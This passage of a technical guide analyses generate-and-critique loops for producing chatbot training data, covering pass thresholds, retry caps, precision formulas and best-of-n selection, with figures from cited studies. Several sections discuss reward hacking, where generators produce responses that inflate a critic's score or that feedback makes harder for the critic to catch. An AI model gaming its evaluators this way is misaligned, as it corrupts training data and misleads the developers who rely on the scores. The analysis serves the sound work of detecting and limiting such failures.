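Failures overlapped in every row, especially for the weak model. Its bad messages may have been bad in several ways, or a halo effect may have lowered its scores together. Either way, multiplying the separate pass rates would have underestimated the yield by more than half.

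Small failure rates add up over a conversation. The best model averaged 98.5 out of 100 but passed every check in only 39% of its 100 dialogues. It averaged 98.8 on the six dialogues about technology, but none of them passed every check. With an 88% pass rate per message, six independent messages and the dialogue-level checks are enough to bring the overall pass rate down to 39%.

Requiring a perfect record would therefore throw away many conversations over one small slip. Song and colleagues instead keep a dialogue for training only if it has no fatal fault, passes every dialogue-level check, and averages more than 0.9 out of 1 across its messages. The seven fatal faults include claiming to send a photo in a text-only chat, contradicting the character's age or job, and giving dangerous advice. Any one of them sets the whole dialogue's score to zero, so good style can't make up for it.

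Because the last condition uses an average, a dialogue can pass even if one message scores very low. If nine messages score 1 and a tenth scores 0.1, the average is 0.91, which passes. A minimum score for each message would fix this.

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also checks for fatal faults before scoring quality. The system builds test conversations that measure how human-like a chatbot is. It uses a separate rubric for fatal faults because that check should miss as few as possible, while the quality rubric should make fine distinctions. A data-collection loop can do the same by rejecting a response on mild suspicion of a serious fault and using ordinary thresholds for everything else. Programs can check for some serious faults, as AnthroDial does when it scans the text for repeated messages.

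### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 7 has no meaning apart from a particular critic, because critics differ so much in severity. The labelled sample from the critic's error measurements shows what each candidate threshold would do. Suppose the accuracy critic in that example had a threshold of 7, and that thresholds of 6 and 8 would have given the other rows of this invented table:

| Threshold | Good responses that pass | Bad responses that pass | Draws per accepted response |
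|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 234 of 240 | 27 of 60 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 222 of 240 | 15 of 60 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 168 of 240 | 6 of 60 | 1.72 |

The last column assumes that the loop replaces each rejected response with a fresh draw. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 cuts the false-pass rate from 25% to 10% and takes 36% more draws. That is probably a good trade for accuracy but not for clarity, where a false pass does less harm, so each dimension should have its own threshold.

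The pass rate depends on the generator as well as the critic. In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 passed every dialogue-level check in 90% of its valid dialogues, while the untrained 9-billion-parameter model did so in 1.1%. AnthroDial's rule for training data would reject almost everything the smaller model generated. Developers who start with a weak generator may need to use a lower threshold for the first round of collection and raise it after training.

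### Stopping when the critic prefers the older answer

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a comparison. One model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, criticises an existing answer and rewrites it, then judges the two versions on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If it picks the rewrite, another round starts from that version. Otherwise, the loop stops and returns the older answer. The cap is ten rounds, but most of the 78,000 prompts in the paper's main dataset got only one or two rewrites.

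A harsh judge doesn't affect this rule, since it marks both versions down equally. Every prompt also yields an answer, because nothing can fail. But the answer may be bad. If the first version is dangerous and the rewrite is slightly worse, the loop returns the first version.

Stopping worked better than rewriting indefinitely. In a loop without the judge, the ninth rewrite beat the sixth only 40% of the time. GPT-4 showed no clear preference between the loops with and without the judge after one or two rounds, but after more rounds it chose the answers from the loop with the judge up to 72.5% of the time. It also chose that loop's answers over the best of ten newly generated ones in 98.4% of comparisons. That margin is far larger than in other studies of rewriting and redrawing, and GPT-4's bias toward longer answers may explain some of it.

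Training on the refined answers also raised models' AlpacaEval scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 84.8, compared with 79.3 after training on the original answers. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 90.5, compared with 88.2. These comparisons show the combined effect of rewriting and stopping, because neither model was also trained on answers from the loop without a judge.

The judge is least reliable in the comparison that ends the loop. Cayir and colleagues showed it each pair of successive answers ten more times in random order. It repeated its first choice 100% of the time when comparing the original answer with the first rewrite, and about 80% of the time by the fourth rewrite. When comparing the final answer with the rejected rewrite that had ended the loop, it repeated its choice close to 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

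If the judge chooses at random once the answers have stopped improving, it will accept one pointless rewrite on average before the loop ends, and three or more in one loop out of eight. Requiring a rewrite to win in both orders would cut the average to a third of a rewrite, if the two verdicts are independent. Cayir and colleagues suggest having several judges vote. Accepting an equally good rewrite does little harm, but each extra rewrite could add a mistake that the judge doesn't notice.

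### Yield and cost

In a loop with a threshold, three numbers determine the yield and the compute required. Let $f$ be the share of first responses that fail, $s$ the chance that a retry passes, and $M$ the retry cap. For now, assume $s$ is the same for every prompt and retry.

A flagged response, meaning one that failed at first, never passes if all $M$ retries fail. The probability of this is $(1-s)^M$, so the yield is

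$$\text{yield} = 1 - f(1-s)^M.$$

The first retry always takes place. The second takes place only if the first fails, which has probability $1-s$, and the third only if both fail, which has probability $(1-s)^2$. Adding these up gives the mean number of retries per flagged response:

$$R = 1 + (1-s) + \dots + (1-s)^{M-1} = \frac{1-(1-s)^M}{s}.$$

Each prompt then requires $1 + fR$ responses on average, and the same number of calls to the critic. For example, if 40% of first responses fail, half of all retries pass and the cap is three retries, then 12.5% of the prompts whose first response fails never get a passing one. The yield is 95%, with an average of 1.7 responses per prompt.

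Retries also use more tokens than first attempts if the prompt includes the failed response and the feedback. Each retry is another chance for the critic to accept a bad response by mistake, so a high yield does not imply high quality.

### What 2.1 retries can hide

In the first round of the proactive-chatbot study, flagged responses took 2.08 retries each, but the paper gives neither the cap nor the share that never passed. Several combinations of $s$ and $M$ give that average. The table lists some of them, calculated for this reference under a constant $s$:

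| Retry cap | Chance that a retry passes | Flagged responses that never pass | All scored responses that never pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 28% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 43% | 11% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 46% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same retry count can therefore come from a loop that fails on more than a quarter of its flagged responses or from one that almost never fails. With a low cap, many responses stop at two or three retries because they have reached the cap without passing, whereas with a high cap, the responses that stop there have passed.

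If the researchers set the maximum to three but ran the algorithm as printed, with its off-by-one error, the implied failure rate is 11% instead of 28%.

The study's chart of the share of dialogues that survived its filter has an axis running only from 60% to 85%, which is weak evidence about the retry cap. If failures were independent, 64% of dialogues would have no failed response with a cap of three, 85% with a cap of four, and 93% with a cap of five. A cap of three or four fits the chart best, but the filter's other condition could also have lowered the share that survived.

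### Caps in practice

Published caps tend to be between three and five, though most of the examples come from related kinds of data. *UniToolCall* and *ToolLoop* both stop after three retries. Lin and colleagues allow up to three revisions before a conversation joins their pool of candidates, which they use to test chatbots, not train them.

*RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) creates practice tasks for models that use software tools. It allows three attempts to find a sequence of function calls that runs correctly. Later, one model rewrites all the user's requests to fit a single story, and another judges the quality of the result. About 63% of tasks pass the judge, compared with about 12% when the rewriting step is removed. If each attempt had a 12% chance of passing, four independent attempts would produce a passing task only 40% of the time, so improving the generation process can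 raise the yield more than adding retries can.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* reports the most complete failure data. Its reference answers took 2.3 rounds on average, and fewer than 3% still failed at the cap of five. Each answer also has a flawed version, which must break certain criteria and meet all the others. Producing these versions took 3.1 rounds on average, and about 8% of attempts failed, most often because the generator accidentally broke another criterion. The answers cover medicine, law, finance and creative writing, so they resemble chatbot data, but they belong to a benchmark and the paper prohibits training on them.

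We can also use these figures to check the assumption that $s$ is constant. If every round had the same chance of passing, averages of 2.3 and 3.1 rounds would imply failure rates of about 8% and 25%. The actual rates were about a third as high, so later rounds must have passed more often than early ones. Pass rates of 25% for first drafts and 55% for rewrites would fit the figures for the reference answers. We would expect this pattern if first drafts often missed a criterion and the feedback then identified it.

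The pass rate can also fall with each retry, because the easy cases pass first and the hard ones remain. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *CUA-GYM* with tasks that teach models to operate a computer. One model sets up each task and another writes a program that checks whether it is complete. If the setup and the checker don't fit together, the models try again for up to five rounds, after which the system rejects and logs the task.

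Wang and colleagues kept the cap at five because they found that most of the tasks still failing by then had ambiguous instructions or were impossible, so rewriting the programs would not fix them. Generating different tasks was more efficient. A chatbot loop can have the same problem with a prompt that asks for a complete legal history in 50 words, or with a critic that rejects every response on some subject.

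### Choosing a cap

If the chance of passing really were constant, there would be no natural place to stop, because the tenth retry would be as good a bet as the first. A cap makes sense because some responses can't be repaired. In this invented example, 10 of 100 flagged responses can never pass, and the other 90 have a 60% chance on each retry:

| Retry | Responses still failing beforehand | Pass rate | Retries per newly accepted response |
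|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 54% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 46 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 24 | 35% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 22% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 12 | 11% | 8.9 |

After five retries, 11 responses have still not passed. Given the average of 1.98 retries per flagged response, the constant-chance formula would predict only about 4 failures. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of failures, so they have to be counted directly.

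To choose the cap, developers can run a pilot on a few hundred flagged responses with a high cap, such as ten, and record the pass rate of each retry. They should stop retrying when another retry would take more attempts per accepted response than a new prompt would. If 62% of first attempts pass, new prompts take 1.6 attempts per accepted response, fewer than any retry in the table. With an unlimited supply of equally useful prompts, the loop shouldn't retry at all. Real prompts are limited, though, and dropping the difficult ones changes what the dataset contains.

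Retries help much more in conversations, because giving up on one response can waste all the turns before it. At the proactive-chatbot study's first-round pass rate of 62.3%, and assuming responses pass independently, only 15% of dialogues would have had four passing responses without retries. Even if the loop abandoned each dialogue at its first failure, it would have needed an average of 15 responses for every dialogue that passed throughout. With up to three retries per response, each passing at the 35% rate from the earlier table, it would have needed 9.5. The saving would be larger if the simulated user's replies were counted too.

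It may therefore make sense to allow more retries late in a conversation than at the start, because a failure in the fifth turn can waste a nearly complete dialogue.

### Responses that reach the cap

The loop needs a plan for responses that never pass. The main options are to keep the last attempt, keep the best one, discard the response or send it to a person.

Keeping the last attempt, as the proactive-chatbot study did, takes the least code but ignores the scores of the earlier attempts.

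Keeping the best attempt, as ProMiSe does, uses those scores, but developers have to define "best" in a way that matches the pass rule. A response that scores 9, 2 and 8 beats one that scores 6, 6 and 6 if they are ranked by average, but loses if they are ranked by lowest score. The second response is probably safer to show a user or carry into later turns.

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also favours scores that are too high by chance. If four attempts are equally good and the critic's noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the highest score will be about 0.6 points too high on average. The critic should score the chosen attempt again before anyone relies on the number. The response should also be marked as failed in the record, or it could later end up among the accepted ones.

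Discarding is the safest choice for single questions. In a conversation, the loop can discard the whole dialogue or go back one turn and continue differently from there. Going back takes less compute, but the simulated user's earlier replies may be part of the problem.

A person can review the responses that keep failing to work out whether the response is bad, the prompt is impossible or the critic is wrong. At the study's first-round rates, about 1,050 of 10,000 first responses would reach a cap of three without passing, and about 180 would reach a cap of five. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 88 hours with a cap of three or 15 hours with a cap of five. If that is too much, a random sample of 50 would show which cause is most common.

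Repeated failures can also justify changing the generator's instructions. AnthroDial saves every rejected dialogue with the failed checks, the critic's reasons and a suggested repair. Some of these dialogues enter the training set after a repair and a second check. When failures of one type accumulate, a model rewrites the part of the instructions that deals with them, and the next batch uses the new version. Song and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the instructions may come to fit quirks of the benchmark. Developers should test any new instructions with a different critic or with people before using them for a large batch.

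### What to log

For each attempt, the log should record the attempt number, the full text, every score and reason, and whether the attempt passed. It should also record the versions of the generator, the critic and their prompts, along with the thresholds and the retry cap. If no attempt passes within the cap, the log should record the failure and what the loop did with the response.

Developers should then calculate three statistics separately for each dimension and type of prompt: the share of first responses that fail, the pass rate of each retry, and the share of responses that never pass. The failure rate could be 3% overall but 1% for small talk and 40% for medical questions.

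A complete log can also be used to test a lower threshold without generating new responses, because it shows which attempt would have passed first. It is less useful for testing a higher threshold, because the loop stopped as soon as a response passed and never generated the retries that a higher threshold would have required.

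## What a pass says about a response

A loop that allows many retries can find an accepted response for almost every prompt and still fill a dataset with bad responses. The important measure for training is precision, the share of accepted responses that are good. Precision depends on the generator as much as on the critic, and it can also depend on how many attempts came before the pass.

### Calculating precision

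Let $g$ be the share of the generator's responses that are good, $a$ the chance that a good response passes, and $b$ the chance that a bad one passes. Then $b$ is the critic's false-pass rate and $a$ is 1 minus its false-reject rate. Developers estimate both rates from a hand-labelled sample.

Of all responses, a share $ga$ is good and passes, and a share $(1-g)b$ is bad and passes. Therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{ga}{ga + (1-g)b}.$$

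In the invented accuracy table used earlier, $g$ is 0.8, $a$ is 0.925 and $b$ is 0.25. The precision is 94%, so about 63,000 of every million responses the critic accepts are inaccurate. The labelled sample only placed $b$ between 16% and 37%, and that uncertainty alone means the precision could be anywhere between 91% and 96%.

With a weaker generator, a pass from the same critic means much less. If 40% of responses are good, the precision is 71%, and if 10% are good, it is 29%. The reason is easier to see in odds:

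$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{g}{1-g}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

A pass multiplies the odds that a response is good by $a/b$, which is 3.7 for this critic. Odds of 4 to 1 become about 15 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become about 2 to 5.

Suppose developers want a precision of 95% and their critic passes 90% of good responses. If 90% of the generator's responses are good, the critic can pass up to 43% of the bad ones. If 60% are good, it can pass at most 7% of the bad ones, and if only 10% are good, about 0.5%. No critic described so far comes near a rate that low, so on difficult prompts, improving the generator is usually more realistic than improving the critic.

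Developers can estimate $g$ for a new batch without labelling it. The pass rate on first attempts is $P = ga + (1-g)b$, so

$$g = \frac{P-b}{a-b}.$$

If the critic above passes 70% of a batch, about two-thirds of the responses are good and the precision is 88%. These estimates hold only if the critic's error rates are the same on the new batch as on the labelled sample.

### Drawing again for one prompt

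Now suppose that the loop replaces each failure with a fresh draw for the same prompt, without feedback, and that $g$, $a$ and $b$ stay the same. Write $p$ for the pass rate $ga + (1-g)b$. To accept a good response on attempt $k$, the loop must fail $k-1$ times and then draw a good response that passes, which has probability $(1-p)^{k-1}ga$. Adding this up over $K$ attempts and dividing by the chance that any attempt passes gives

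$$\frac{ga\,\dfrac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}}{1-(1-p)^K} = \frac{ga}{p}.$$

$K$ cancels, leaving the precision of a single attempt. For one prompt, more draws raise the yield and use more compute but don't change the precision.

### Why late passes are worse

A batch of prompts behaves differently, because some prompts are harder than others. The table, calculated for this reference, shows what happens over five attempts to 1,000 prompts, half easy ($g = 0.9$) and half hard ($g = 0.1$), when the critic has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$.

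| Attempt | Prompts still without a pass | Share of them that are hard | Accepted on this attempt | Of those, good | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 550 | 450 | 82% |
| 2 | 450 | 81% | 169 | 102 | 60% |
| 3 | 281 | 95% | 84 | 36 | 43% |
| 4 | 197 | 99% | 55 | 19 | 36% |
| 5 | 142 | over 99% | 39 | 13 | 34% |

Increasing the number of attempts from one to five raises the yield from 55% to 90% but lowers precision from 82% to 69%. The retries added 346 accepted responses, 176 of them bad.

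The critic is the same on every attempt, and a response that passes is good 98% of the time on an easy prompt and 33% of the time on a hard one, whichever attempt it comes from. But easy prompts pass early, so by the third attempt almost all the remaining prompts are hard ones, for which most responses are bad. When a response passes late, therefore, the generator probably can't answer the prompt well and the critic has probably missed a flaw.

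A stricter threshold for late attempts helps only partly. Raising the invented accuracy critic's threshold from 7 to 8 would raise precision on the hard prompts from 29% to 44%, so more than half of the passes would still be bad. A person should therefore check late passes before they count as accepted, or the loop should stop sooner on such prompts.

### Lucky scores

Noise in the critic's scores also causes false passes. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a response's scores would average 3.4 over many calls. If single scores are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the response passes 11.5% of the time. If the generator keeps writing responses of that quality, the chance that at least one of five passes is $1 - 0.885^5$, or 46%.

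The passing score is misleading. A response that deserves 3.4 averages 4.24 when it passes, because it passes only when the critic happens to score it high enough above 3.4 to clear the threshold.

The remedy is to score each passing response again and accept it only if the new score also passes. This reduces the chance of accepting a 3.4 within five attempts from 46% to 6%. The new score should be used alone, not averaged with the first, because the average keeps half of the luck in the first score. Of the 3.4s that pass once, 12% pass on a fresh score, but 25% would pass on the average.

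A good response that deserves a score of 4.6 passes both scorings 78% of the time, so only about a fifth of such responses are regenerated. The second scoring adds one call to the critic, and only for responses that pass the first.

Rescoring a response with the same critic can catch only passes that were due to chance, not mistakes the critic makes every time. A critic at temperature 0 may give almost exactly the same score again, in which case a different critic is a better second check.

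### The ceiling on repeated attempts at code

Programming tasks are useful for studying false passes because a program can pass a short set of tests and fail a longer one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. They distinguished coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the draws, from the ability to identify that answer. On a set of maths problems, a small Llama 3 model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 draws to 98.44% with 10,000. But when majority voting or a reward model chose the final answer, the largest gain in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

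For code, the obvious way around this was to keep generating programs until one passed its tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined what happens when the tests are incomplete. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks whose original tests leave gaps, and extended versions with many more hidden tests. The original tests served as the critic, and the extended tests showed which accepted programs were correct. Most models generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task.

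One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

With unlimited attempts, a model eventually gets a passing program for every task where it can pass at all, so its accuracy equals its precision. Stroebl and colleagues found that this ceiling on accuracy was lower for weaker models, and that the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some weak models, the ceiling was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, so no number of extra attempts would let them match it. The precision formula predicts the direction of this result, because a weaker model has a lower $g$. The researchers speculate that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs.

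Poor tests on a minority of tasks caused most of the gap. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

Programs that passed only the original tests were also worse in ways that neither set of tests checked. When the researchers asked for a particular naming style, line length or comments, these programs followed the instructions less often than correct programs did. Similarly, an inaccurate response that a critic wrongly passes may also be weaker on qualities that are not scored.

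### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for false passes. A correct program earned 1 point, a false pass lost $c$ points and giving no answer scored 0. They shuffled each model's 200 programs per task 1,000 times and measured the average reward for every possible limit on attempts. When $c$ was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though computation carried no penalty. When $c$ was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

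A simple rule explains these low numbers. If passes on the next attempt have precision $q$, each one earns $q - (1-q)c$ on average, which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the harm from a false pass equals the benefit from a good response, another attempt is worthwhile only if its precision is above 50%. If the harm is four times the benefit, the precision must be above 80%. For the 1,000 prompts in the table above, the loop would stop after two attempts under the 50% threshold and after one under the 80% threshold.

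The researchers attribute this to the same mixture of easy and hard prompts. Most tasks were ones a model either nearly always or rarely solved. Their simplified model uses values measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with 58% of tasks easy and 42% hard. On easy tasks 87% of programs are correct, and on hard tasks 13% are. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones. From these values I calculate a precision of 84% on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

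Some models followed this pattern less closely. The share of false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for a 70-billion-parameter Llama but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which made many more attempts worthwhile at low values of $c$. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### From code to conversation

The precision formula is not specific to code, so the ceiling also applies to chatbot responses whenever the critic passes some bad ones. The figure of five attempts does not apply to chatbot data, because it depends on how difficult the tasks were and how harmful a false pass was.

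The biggest unknown is how difficulty varies across chat prompts. If a batch is all small talk that the generator handles about equally well, late passes are almost as good as early ones. A batch that mixes small talk with medical questions is more like the programming tasks. The pass rate at each retry gives a hint. If retries are fresh draws, a falling rate means that the prompts differ, and precision is probably falling too.

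A critic also makes errors that tests don't. In the coding study, the tests accepted every correct program and gave each program the same result every time. A critic rejects some good responses, which lowers $a/b$, and it can pass a response by chance. Both errors lower the ceiling or speed up the decline.

The harm from a false pass is harder to judge for training data than for programs. A program with a hidden bug can cause damage the day someone installs it, whereas one slightly dull response among a million does almost none. But a response that tells the user to drive a misfuelled car could be dangerous. A large $c$, which allows few attempts, therefore makes sense for prompts where a bad response would be dangerous.

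Stroebl and colleagues hypothesize that weak generators combined with imperfect checks can't produce datasets good enough to train competitive reasoning models, but they trained no models to test this.

### Best-of-n by the critic's own count

With best-of-n, a selected response hasn't passed anything and has only beaten the other draws. The usual measure of success is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected response beats a single ordinary response from the same generator. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is at most

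$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

To see why, suppose we draw $n+1$ responses and set one aside as the ordinary response. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the top response is among the other $n$ with probability $n/(n+1)$. Ties can only lower this probability, so the limit is 80% for $n=4$ and 94% for $n=16$.

This argument uses the critic's own scores, so it would hold even if those scores were meaningless numbers computed from the letters of the response. Best-of-4 would still win 80% of comparisons when judged by that critic, but 50% when judged by people. A high win rate under the critic that made the selection is therefore no evidence of quality. The proactive-chatbot study has the same circularity.

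### How far selection can drift

Selection also changes what kind of text enters the dataset. A small KL divergence from the generator's ordinary responses suggests that its other abilities survive. Many papers treated the best-of-n formula given earlier, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, as the exact divergence, until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. For a generator with two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with $n$.

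A cruder but often more useful limit is that best-of-n can make any response at most $n$ times as likely as it was before, because a response can be selected only if one of the $n$ draws produced it. If 1% of the generator's responses contain some trick that inflates the critic's score, at most 4% of best-of-4 selections can contain it, and at most 16% of best-of-16 selections.

Beirami and colleagues also analysed the loop that redraws until a response reaches a threshold, which they call "rewind-and-repeat". If a share $w$ of ordinary responses reaches the threshold, the loop needs $1/w$ draws on average, its win rate is $1 - w/2$, and its KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$. The table compares the two methods at the same average number of draws.

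| | Best-of-4 | Redrawing until a response scores in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 4 | 4 |
| Win rate according to the critic, if ties are rare | 80% | 87.5% |
| KL divergence | at most 0.64 | 1.39 |
| Largest increase in any response's probability | 4 times | 4 times |

With the same number of draws, the threshold gets higher scores than best-of-n but also causes more drift. That drift depends only on where the threshold lies, so for a single prompt it doesn't grow when developers allow more attempts. With best-of-n, every extra draw pushes the selection further towards whatever the critic scores highest.

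### When more samples hurt

Pushing scores higher helps only while the highest scores belong to good responses. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically and in experiments that best-of-$n$ can improve and then get worse as $n$ grows. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose with $n$, peaked and fell, while the critic's scores for the selected answers kept climbing.

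Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when this happens for questions that have a correct answer. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one. With few draws, the result depends on average scores, which are usually higher for correct answers. With many draws, it depends on the extreme scores, and therefore on how widely the scores spread. If the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out, an incorrect answer will eventually get the top score.

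The turnover point follows from a standard approximation: the highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Let $c$ now stand for correct answers and $w$ for wrong ones. Setting the two maxima equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

For example, Yano and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reward model score a Llama 3 model's answers to grade-school maths problems. Correct answers averaged 6.4 with a variance of 2.2, and incorrect ones averaged 2.5 with a variance of 7.5. The averages differ by 3.9 and the standard deviations by 1.255, so

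$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3.9}{1.255}\right)^2 \approx 4.83, \qquad n^\star \approx 125.$$

Up to roughly 125 draws, the best correct answer tends to beat the best incorrect one, and beyond that the order reverses. This number is only a rough estimate, because the calculation applies a formula for single problems to summary figures for a whole set. It is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the standard deviation for correct answers were 1.7 instead of 1.48, the reversal would come at about 1,150 draws.

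The conditions for a turnover, a higher average score for correct answers and a wider spread for incorrect ones, held in 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. The turnover often lies far beyond any realistic number of draws, so these cases did not necessarily get worse in practice. For most of the critics they tested, accuracy over all problems was still rising slowly at 8,192 draws.

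A loop with a cap of three retries will rarely get near such numbers. But the same contest between tails affects the choice of threshold. Suppose good responses score 7.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.8, bad ones score 6 with a standard deviation of 1.6, and 60% of responses are good. Treating the scores as normally distributed, I calculate:

| Threshold | Good responses that pass | Bad responses that pass | Precision |
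|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 50% | 74% |
| 7 | 73% | 27% | 81% |
| 8 | 27% | 11% | 79% |
| 9 | 3% | 3% | 60% |

Raising the critic's threshold from 6 to 7 improves the dataset, but raising it to 9 leaves the dataset no better than the generator's unfiltered output, because good and bad responses are equally likely to score that high. Developers who plan to use a very strict threshold should check by hand that the top-scoring responses are the best ones.

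### Cautious selection

Several methods try to keep the benefit of extra draws without the later decline. Yano and colleagues propose stopping early. Their program fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far, without using information about which answers are correct. It treats the curve with the higher scores as the correct answers, estimates $n^\star$ and stops drawing once it has passed that number. For one critic, on the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy fell from 19% with 32 draws to 6% with 8,192. With early stopping, it was 12%. Over all problems, accuracy was slightly higher with early stopping (35.0%) than without it (34.3%), and early stopping used about a third fewer draws.

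The rule never stops before 32 draws because the approximation is unreliable with fewer, so it is useless in a loop that makes four attempts.

Pessimistic scoring lowers the score of responses that the critic may not be able to judge. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block trained a small network to reproduce the critic's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network's error is larger for unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the critic's score. Responses that score highly because they are unusual then lose their advantage.

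Tests of the method used three sets of reasoning problems, with up to 512 draws per problem. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512 draws.

| Selection by | Grade-school maths | Harder maths | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Critic's score minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
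| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on every set. On the two harder sets, however, the best method was to choose the most ordinary answer without using the critic's score, which suggests that the critic was of little use there. The gain from pessimism may be smaller with a better critic.

The method also needs access to the critic's internal workings, which companies that host critics generally don't provide. A simpler version is to score each response several times and require the average minus one standard deviation to reach the threshold. This guards against noisy scores but not against a response that the critic consistently misjudges.

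Huang and colleagues apply pessimism to the whole selection by limiting how far it can drift from the generator's ordinary responses. They prove that the resulting algorithm doesn't get worse as $n$ grows. Yu, Wu and Block argue that this algorithm is too conservative in practice, because it penalises all unusual responses, including unusually good ones.

### Whether best-of-n needs replacing

Sriraman and Block (2026) conclude in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that developers need not abandon plain best-of-n for these defences. When responses are simply right or wrong, best-of-n is optimal if $n$ is well chosen, a result they credit to Huang and colleagues. Sriraman and Block prove that the same holds, up to a logarithmic factor, when the goal is to win as many comparisons as possible. "Optimal" means that no other way of choosing among the draws,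 given only the critic's scores, can guarantee a much better result.

The two papers disagree about other kinds of response because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues measure average quality, which a few very good or very bad responses can change a lot. The other paper uses a win rate, which measures how often a response is better but not by how much. A win rate is a sensible measure for dull or slightly clumsy chat responses but a poor one for dangerous advice, because a response that could do serious harm counts as only one lost comparison.

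Part of Sriraman and Block's proof gives a guarantee that developers can calculate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of pairs of ordinary responses that the critic and people would rank differently. Because best-of-n makes any response at most $n$ times as likely, the critic's count of wins can exceed the true count by at most $n\varepsilon$. If ties are rare, the true win rate is therefore at least

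$$\frac{n}{n+1} - n\varepsilon.$$

With 1% disagreement, the guaranteed minimum win rate is highest at nine draws, where it is 81%. With 5% disagreement, it peaks at 60%, for three or four draws. Above about 8%, it is no higher than 50% for any $n$. Actual results should be better than this worst case. But critics and people often disagree on far more than 8% of pairs, so the mathematical guarantee alone gives little assurance for open-ended dialogue.

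Choosing $n$ well is the hard part, because it requires knowing how often the critic is wrong. Sriraman and Block offer a variant that is less sensitive to the number of draws. It draws $N$ responses and returns a random one from the top $N/M$, such as one of the top 16 out of 64. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows, because it doesn't always return the highest-scoring response. Developers must still choose $M$, which has the same role as $n$.

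The variant resembles a threshold set separately for each prompt. A fixed threshold can reject every response to a hard prompt, but the variant always returns one, even if all 64 are bad.

### What changes with feedback

Nearly all of these results assume that every draw comes from the same generator with the same prompt. Feedback breaks that assumption, so most of the guarantees no longer hold.

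Feedback can change both $g$ and $b$, so the precision for a single prompt no longer stays constant. The limit $n/(n+1)$ fails because a rewrite doesn't have the same chance of a top score as the first draft. The limits on drift also fail, because a response that the generator would write once in a million fresh draws may become likely once the feedback suggests it. The turnover formula, the optimality of best-of-n and the guarantee for choosing from the top scores also depend on independent draws. Stroebl and colleagues didn't test any form of feedback, so their small numbers of attempts don't carry over directly either.

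The precision formula still holds if each attempt has its own values of $g$, $a$ and $b$. In the earlier table of 1,000 prompts, passes on the second attempt had a precision of 60% without feedback. If feedback raises the share of good responses on hard prompts from 10% to 40%, that precision rises to 81%, almost as high as on the first attempt. If feedback instead makes the generator's mistakes harder for the critic to detect, so that the false-pass rate on hard prompts doubles to 40%, the precision falls to 43%. A person can usually tell this reward hacking from real improvement by labeling 50 responses that passed on the second attempt, because in a sample of that size a gap as large as the one between 81% and 43% is unlikely to be due to chance.

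## What enters the training set and what is left out

By the time a response passes, the loop has produced failed attempts, scores and criticisms. A real user will see none of this, so very little of it belongs in the training set.

### The stored record

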